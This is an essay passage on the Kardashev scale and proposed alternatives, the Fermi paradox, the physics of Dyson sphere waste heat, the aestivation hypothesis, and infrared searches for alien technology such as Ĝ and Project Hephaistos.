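Ćirković compares the Kardashev scale with several alternatives. In one, Csaba Kecskes proposed four basic types of civilization: planet dwellers, asteroid dwellers, interstellar travellers and interstellar space dwellers. Kecskes distinguished them by their transport, communications, materials and energy, and later added six more types. Ćirković agrees with Kecskes's aim of not assuming that bigger is better, but finds the scheme too complicated to catch on soon.

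Zoltán Galántai instead ranked civilizations by the disasters they could survive. A civilization at the lowest level might not survive a local catastrophe, while one at the highest would be immune to every threat. Ćirković objects that nobody could observe such robustness from afar. He adds that even Galántai had to link the higher levels to a wider spread through space, which reintroduces the colonization and resource use that Kardashev's types are based on.

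Ćirković is more favourable to astrophysicist John Barrow's scale, which ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can control. It runs from everyday objects through genes, molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. He recommends using it alongside Kardashev's. The two scales are connected because a civilization that could engineer nuclei might run fusion more efficiently than a star does and have less need for a Dyson sphere.

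But Barrow's scale is open to the same objection as Galántai's. An astronomer many light-years away could not normally tell whether a civilization rearranges individual atoms. Pairing the scales describes a civilization we already know well more fully, but it does little to help us find others.

### Newer scales and what astronomers could observe

Several recent proposals try to add efficiency or computation to the scale. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, counts how many times per second a civilization could set a bit of matter to a chosen state. The index is

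Ξ = K + B, with B = (1/10) × log10(ε₀ / ε)

K is the civilization's number on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, and ε is the energy it spends on each operation. The reference value ε₀, 2.6×10^-23 joules, is the least energy needed to erase a bit at the temperature of the microwave background. Humanity has a K of 0.73 and, for its computer logic, a B of −0.78, for a total of −0.05. Reaching Sagan's Type 1.0 with present technology would add 0.27 to the total, while bringing our logic to the physical limit would add 0.78. This puts Ćirković's idea of optimization on a numerical scale, which he had not done himself.

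It also weakens the case for including Barrow's levels. Gurses finds that the minimum energy needed to reset a random bit is the same whether a civilization works with large objects, atoms or the spins of particles. Smaller devices have made human computing much more energy-efficient by bringing it closer to that minimum, which has stayed the same.

Astronomers could measure only part of this index. Gurses acknowledges that an observer could work out a civilization's power from its waste heat, but not its energy per operation without also knowing how many operations it performs. The temperature of the heat gives one clue, because a civilization that gives off its heat at 300 kelvin loses at least 0.20 on the index compared with one near the temperature of the microwave background. About 0.57 of humanity's shortfall comes from the inefficiency of our devices and power supply, which a distant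 observer could not measure from heat.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates how much machine computing a civilization could support by multiplying its power, the share of that power it devotes to computing, and the number of operations it gets from each joule. At 10^12 operations per joule, a rough figure for AI hardware in 2026, humanity's entire energy supply could run the equivalent of about two billion human brains. A Type 1.0 civilization could run about a trillion. These brain counts could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, since estimates of the brain's processing rate vary a hundredfold.

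Of the three quantities, only power could be inferred from waste heat. Sharma uses the same efficiency for every type, so if each civilization devotes all its power to computing, the new scale ranks them in the same order as the old one. Letting efficiency and the share of power used for computing vary would make the ranking more informative but impossible to check from afar. Sharma leaves Kardashev's scale unchanged and does not offer the new one as a replacement.

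*Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) does propose a replacement that divides the world's energy production by the number of calculations that Bitcoin miners perform. Gurovich chose Bitcoin because it offers a public record of computing that is hard to forge. But the measure fell by 14 orders of magnitude between 2009 and 2024 almost entirely because Bitcoin mining grew, while energy production changed by only about 30%. The measure also has no obvious counterpart in a civilization without Bitcoin, and astronomers could not observe such a counterpart if it existed.

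Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, keep energy as a measure but separate it from size, plotting a civilization's yearly energy use against the radius of the region from which it can obtain resources. Kardashev's types mark a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilization could collect within a given radius. Real civilizations that live on starlight must fall below this limit because they always lose some *exergy*, the part of their energy that can do useful work.

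The separation matters because a civilization can spread widely without using much more energy. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now. In one, people have access to resources from Venus to Neptune but use only about a third more energy than today, which would make them about Type 0.74. Only one of the ten passes Type 1.0. Civilizations that expand this way may be among the hardest to detect. This is a problem for Ćirković's superadditivity if he means it to apply to the volume of space a civilization controls as well as its power.

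This proposal meets Ćirković's test better than the others do, but not fully. Waste heat could reveal energy use, and the location of artefacts might give a minimum size for the region. But the region also includes resources that a civilization could use but has left alone, and these would look natural. The total heat also doesn't show how much useful work the energy did before it became waste heat.

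Haqq-Misra and colleagues also consider civilizations above the luminosity limit, including "stellivores" that would feed on matter pulled from a companion star. They suggest checking known pairs of stars for signs of steering, movement towards new stars or deliberate control of the flow of matter. Astronomers can look for these signs, but natural processes can also produce such pairs, so an unusual pair would not be enough to show that anyone controls it.

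Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, considers further alternatives, including stored information, spacecraft speed, machine intelligence and lifespan. Corbet calls Kardashev's levels crude but finds "no obvious better replacement", partly because intelligence is hard to measure and lifespan may matter more to some species than to others. Yet Corbet expects technological civilizations to level off far below Type 2, because they either cannot build Dyson spheres or have no use for so much power. If that is right, no civilization would reach most of the scale's range, even if no better scale is available.

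## Would efficient civilizations explain the silence?

If all civilizations level off far below Type 3, that solves the version of the Fermi paradox based on the Kardashev scale, but not necessarily the others. Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, lists the versions that Ćirković distinguished in his 2018 book *The Great Silence*, including the Kardashev one: "There is no Kardashev's Type 3 civilization in the Milky Way." Fermi's original question was about visitors to Earth, and a "weak" version extends it to the whole Solar System. The "strong" version covers every trace of other civilizations in the observable universe.

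A reason why nobody took over the Galaxy would explain the missing Type 3 civilization, but thousands of Type 2 civilizations could still be in plain view. The strong version also requires a reason why astronomers have not noticed any of the smaller civilizations. Ćirković's 2008 essay answers both problems by proposing that city-states do not expand and are so efficient that we would struggle to see them.

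### The street-lamp argument

Ćirković compares a civilization to a city at night. Light that escapes into the sky doesn't illuminate the street, so a city that looks bright from above has inefficient street lamps. He applies the same reasoning to radio waves, microwaves and other forms of energy, and concludes that astronomers are more likely to detect a wasteful civilization than an efficient one. If advanced civilizations are so efficient that "every single photon counts", they should be nearly invisible, whether or not they want to hide.

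This led him to think that the search for a "Great Filter" was misplaced. The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to produce a civilization that spreads through its galaxy. It may lie in our past, for instance if life rarely begins, or in our future, in which case most societies like ours fail before they spread. Some writers have concluded that finding life elsewhere would be bad news for us. Ćirković replies that we observe only the absence of galactic empires. If empires are a small share of the possible futures, the filter removes only that share, and their absence is neither a good nor a bad sign for humanity. He was less dismissive in 2006, when he and Bradbury wrote that migration to the Galaxy's cold rim would add another layer to the filter.

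His reply works better against the pessimism than against the filter itself. A near-universal preference for staying at home would also be a filter, though a harmless one, and its near-universality would still need explaining. The empty sky doesn't prove that civilizations have this preference, because a galaxy with no other civilizations would look the same. Ćirković says the absence of empires only weakly supports the city-state model. Efficiency may not be needed to explain the silence at all. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, once scientific uncertainties are properly included, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe.

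### Where the heat goes

A city with more efficient street lamps looks darker from above because it lights the same streets with less power, but only as long as nobody uses the saved energy to run more lamps. But a civilization that captures all its star's light has to radiate the same amount of power no matter how efficiently it uses that light.

This is a serious problem for the 2008 argument, because Ćirković's advanced civilizations have already reached Type 2 and would shine in the infrared about as brightly as their stars had shone before. Ćirković and Bradbury had written two years earlier that astronomers should still be able to observe such civilizations in the infrared unless the civilizations went to great lengths to hide or disguise their heat.

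A civilization can choose the temperature of its waste heat by choosing the size of its radiator. Rearranging the energy balance for a Dyson sphere gives the radius it needs:

R = √(L / 4πσT⁴)

A sphere radiating the Sun's entire output at 300 kelvin needs a radius of about 1.7 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun). At 30 kelvin it needs about 172 AU, nearly six times Neptune's distance. The table shows how the sphere's appearance changes with temperature. Its last column assumes computers that work at the physical limit. WISE, the NASA infrared telescope that supplied data for the largest searches, recorded wavelengths up to about 28 micrometres.

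| Temperature | Radius | Brightest near | Heat emitted below 28 micrometres | Computation compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 10 micrometres | 87% | 1 |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 29 micrometres | 23% | 3.1 |
| 30 K | 172 AU | 97 micrometres | 0.003% | 10.5 |

The cold sphere emits as much power as the warm one, but almost none of it at wavelengths WISE could record. A telescope sensitive near 100 micrometres could detect it, though cold interstellar dust also emits at those wavelengths. The sphere would also block its star's visible light at any temperature.

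Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asks which temperature a builder would choose. For a sphere of computers that reach the physical limit, he derives the number of operations per second:

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

T* is the temperature of the star's surface, and T is the temperature of the sphere. The last factor is the share of the starlight's energy that an ideal engine could turn into useful work. The 4/3 arises because radiation carries more entropy per unit of energy than ordinary heat flow at the same temperature.

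A colder sphere computes more, but the gains shrink quickly. Computation rises only as the fourth root of the sphere's area, and so of its mass if the thickness stays the same. Doubling the mass adds about 20% more computation. Lowering the temperature from 300 to 30 kelvin gives about ten times the computation but takes 10,000 times the mass. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. At 172 AU, a shell of the same thickness would need some 30,000 Earths, far more than the mass of all the Sun's planets together. Thinner material would reduce both masses but not their ratio.

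Wright therefore expects Dyson spheres to be fairly warm. Builders with too little material to catch most of a star's light would do best to put what they have very close to the star, where it would run hot and might glow in near-infrared or even visible light. Such structures would be almost the opposite of the cold, dark computers that Ćirković and Bradbury had in mind, although Wright cautions that real builders may face constraints nobody has thought of.

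His analysis also removes one reason to build Bradbury's Matrioshka brain. If the computers work at the physical limit, an outer shell alone can do as much computation as an outer and an inner shell together. Nesting can help when computers fall well short of the limit, as ours do, or when the energy supports living things. In one example, five shells at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin use the same energy repeatedly and get useful work equal to about 3.6 times the star's output. This could justify a very cold outer shell, but that shell would still have to radiate the star's full output.

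A civilization could hide some of its power by sending it away in a narrow beam. In Wright's ideal case, a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun could beam away about 97% of the energy and give off the remaining 3% as heat, at about 160 kelvin. Someone outside the beam would see very little. But the sphere could not use the beamed energy for computing, since computation turns energy into heat. It could not store its star's output for long either, because it would soon grow hot enough to break apart.

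A civilization of computers can therefore be hard to see if it uses little power or gives off its heat at very low temperatures. But using little power would severely limit how much it could compute. A society with humanity's present energy supply and computers at 30 kelvin could do at most one two-trillionth of the computation of a 300-kelvin Dyson sphere. The inhabitants of Introdus might accept that limit, but a society that follows Dick's Intelligence Principle probably wouldn't.

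### One exception is enough

Even if efficient civilizations are invisible, they explain the silence only if almost all civilizations are efficient. An explanation that fails if even a few civilizations behave differently has a flaw called non-exclusivity. Ćirković and Bradbury raise this objection to theories in which civilizations destroy themselves or natural disasters wipe them out. Ćirković repeated the objection in 2008, pointing to the large number of places in the Galaxy where life might arise.

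To explain the silence, efficiency would have to keep virtually every civilization at home. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, that would do little to explain the silence. The same is true if 99% stay at home. If each of 1,000 civilizations independently had a 99% chance of staying at home, the chance that none expanded would be about four in 100,000. With a million civilizations, that chance would reach one half only if each had less than a one-in-a-million chance of expanding.

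Ćirković and Bradbury think their theory explains the silence better than its rivals. If a hundred civilizations each destroyed themselves in a war, we would have to explain a hundred unrelated causes. Their theory accounts for every civilization's silence with one set of physical facts and one preference for efficient computing. A shared cause does help, because the civilizations' choices are then no longer independent. But while the laws of thermodynamics apply to everyone, the preference for efficiency is an assumption about minds that evolved separately, and it could be false even if the physics is right.

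The 2008 paper has the same weakness. Its arguments from ethics, politics and changed motives show why many civilizations might stay at home, but not why every one would. Its argument from the resources needed for travel comes closer, because distance raises that requirement for everyone, though small probes reduce it. Ćirković also mentions a scenario he had proposed elsewhere, in which Type 3 civilizations are possible but have not yet had time to form. A universal delay would leave no exceptions, but the preference for efficiency would then be unnecessary to explain the silence. He concedes that the astronomical argument is not conclusive in itself.

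Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have proposed a different limit, which Likavčan discusses. In their "Sustainability Solution", civilizations that keep growing exponentially exhaust their resources and collapse before they can fill the Galaxy. This limit applies whatever a civilization's goals are. But a civilization could spread without growing exponentially. If its frontier moves outward at a steady speed, the volume inside grows only as the cube of time, and even a slow frontier could cross the Galaxy in a fraction of the Galaxy's age.

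### Civilizations that wait

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) later concede that civilizations content to stay at home might be common but are "not a solid explanation" for the silence, because impatient ones that we could detect might also exist. They instead propose the *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation. It holds that old civilizations have already spread widely and are now dormant until the universe gets colder.

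They would wait because erasing bits takes less energy in the cold. As the universe expands, the microwave background will cool for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of about 2.7×10^-30 kelvin, set by faint radiation associated with the accelerating expansion. A joule saved until then could power about 10^30 times as many erasures as it can today. Converting the mass of the Earth to energy then would support more computation than converting the whole observable universe now.

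Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the full gain may be unattainable. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, quantum effects cause most of the errors in a computer's memory, so further cooling no longer reduces them. A civilization that started work at that temperature would wait about 270 billion years and gain a factor of roughly 300 million, which might still be worthwhile.

The hypothesis assumes that some civilizations matured long before ours and can expand over large regions, coordinate their members and hold their territory. At least some must choose to sleep, and their sleep must be almost invisible. Sandberg and colleagues admit that if the explanation relied on everyone making the same choice, one unusual civilization, or even one group within it, would break it. They answer that the sleepers would enforce the silence by leaving machines on guard, which could stop newcomers from launching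 self-replicating probes. We might live inside such a territory without knowing it.

This explanation handles exceptions better than the city-state model does, but it reintroduces the empire. The guardians' owners must have expanded across a huge volume before they went to sleep, and Ćirković had argued in 2008 that advanced civilizations would not do this. The guardians must also keep working for hundreds of billions of years and tolerate a young civilization like ours until it becomes a threat.

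Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilization gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. They say Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must dump its entropy into the microwave background, when today's universe has many other places to put it. For example, a civilization with a hot body and a cold one can run an engine between them to power the erasure of bits, and put the resulting entropy into the cold body until the two temperatures are equal. If the engine is perfectly reversible, the number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, and not on the temperature of the background.

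Waiting would be worthwhile only after a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that until then, a civilization has a reason to acquire as much of the universe as possible, even matter already in equilibrium. This is a strong objection because it removes the main reason to sleep and adds one to expand. However, they used a simplified model, and they warn that the real expanding universe might invalidate both their argument and the one they criticize.

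Under their argument, a civilization could also be inconspicuous if it ran on stored differences in temperature and kept its entropy in its own reservoirs instead of radiating heat into space. But it could not do this for long with a star's whole output, for the reason Wright gives, so the option is open mainly to civilizations that use little power.

### What infrared surveys have found

When Ćirković wrote in 2008 that other galaxies seemed to have no Type 3 civilizations, he relied on a 1999 search by the astronomer James Annis. Spiral galaxies that rotate faster are usually more luminous, so Annis looked for ones that were too faint for their rotation. This method works however cold the waste heat is, because it looks for missing starlight, but Annis's sample was small.

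In the Ĝ survey, short for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies", Wright and his colleagues used WISE data to search about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported that none was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared for the figure to exceed 50%, and natural dust can produce the same effect. One of the 50 is Arp 220, a galaxy where dust absorbs the light of intense star formation.

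The survey found no such extreme galaxies among 100,000, so they probably make up fewer than about one in 33,000 of the kind surveyed. This is good evidence that civilizations rarely capture nearly all of a galaxy's starlight and give it off as mid-infrared heat. The evidence about smaller civilizations is much weaker. A civilization that used a tenth of the starlight in a large galaxy could escape notice, although it would still rank at about Type 3.06. The survey could also miss heat given off at very low temperatures. Ćirković reasonably concluded that the important question was now whether astronomers could detect Type 2.x civilizations.

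Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, searches for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues combined WISE data with visible-light measurements from the European satellite Gaia. They found that fewer than one in 50,000 of the roughly 270,000 stars within 100 parsecs (326 light-years), or about five stars at most, could have a sphere near 300 kelvin that captures 90% of the star's light. For the 290 million stars out to 5,000 parsecs, the limit was weaker, about one in 1,250, because distant spheres would look faint, and dusty stars can resemble spheres.

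In 2024 the team searched about five million objects for specific candidates. They compared each object's brightness at visible and infrared wavelengths with models of a star inside a partial Dyson sphere, and used a neural network to help reject images where nearby clouds of gas and dust distorted the measurement. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs with more infrared light than astronomers could easily explain.

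Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion then found radio sources close to three of the seven. They suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars supplied the extra infrared light, since WISE images are too blurred to separate objects so close together. In 2025 they published much sharper radio images of the source near candidate G. It had three compact parts and the properties of a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre, and they detected no radio waves from the red dwarf itself. A background galaxy is therefore the likely explanation for candidate G, but the other cases remain unsettled.

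Hephaistos is well suited to finding the kind of sphere Wright expects. Collectors in a swarm would shade one another, and he finds that a swarm arranged for computing would let through roughly 14% of the starlight. Gaia could still detect the star, and WISE could detect the swarm's heat. A more complete sphere might hide its star from Gaia, and WISE would detect almost nothing from one at 30 kelvin. A city-state with modest power would be too faint to detect at any temperature. Ćirković and Bradbury's preferred location, the Galaxy's rim, is also at least 12,000 parsecs away, far beyond the range of these searches.

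### Colder, farther and harder to recognize

Dysonian SETI is a response to these difficulties. Ćirković quotes the 2011 proposal he wrote with Bradbury and Dvorsky. They wanted researchers to look for traces of technology, study how postbiological societies might develop, accept a wider range of targets and work more closely with astrobiologists.

Ćirković and Bradbury had already recommended searching the edges of nearby spiral galaxies, where cold computers might collect, and the interiors of giant molecular clouds, which can be as cold as 10 kelvin but last only about a million years. They also thought that any alien probes in our solar system would most likely be in its cold outer regions, the Kuiper belt and Oort cloud. They predicted that ordinary radio searches would find nothing, but this is a weak test of their theory because an empty galaxy would produce the same result. Finding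 large-scale engineering at the edge of another galaxy would be much better evidence.

Searching for cold objects requires far-infrared observations and a check for missing visible light, which distinguishes a hidden star from an ordinary dust cloud. Wright's results are a reason to search for warmer objects too, because a civilization with little building material would work close to its star. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for signs that someone is conserving matter, such as galaxies that lose unusually little gas or clusters more massive than cosmology predicts. They note that moving whole galaxies to prevent collisions would be very conspicuous, and nobody has seen it.

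Ćirković expects discovery to be gradual, as better instruments find more and more objects with no good natural explanation. His example in 2015 was KIC 8462852, a star whose light dipped irregularly by large amounts. Later observations showed that the dips were deeper in blue light than in red, which is the pattern fine dust would produce. Better data made both the star and Hephaistos candidate G less mysterious, so a growing list of anomalies would be weak evidence of civilizations unless the cases remained unexplained after similar follow-up.

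Ćirković's *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018) describes mature technology that blends into nature. The 2006 paper by Ćirković and Bradbury had already credited the novelist Karl Schroeder with suggesting that civilizations might transfer their thinking into their environment. Likavčan similarly argues that technology on Earth is a temporary layer that should fold back into the biosphere. If civilizations develop this way, a search for anomalies could miss the oldest ones entirely, and failing to find them would not count against the idea.

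Physics still limits how much power such a civilization could use. The Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight and gives it off as heat whether or not anyone uses it. A civilization that ran entirely on that energy could reach about Type 1.1 without warming its planet. To approach Type 2, it would have to catch starlight that would otherwise escape into space, and its system would no longer look natural.
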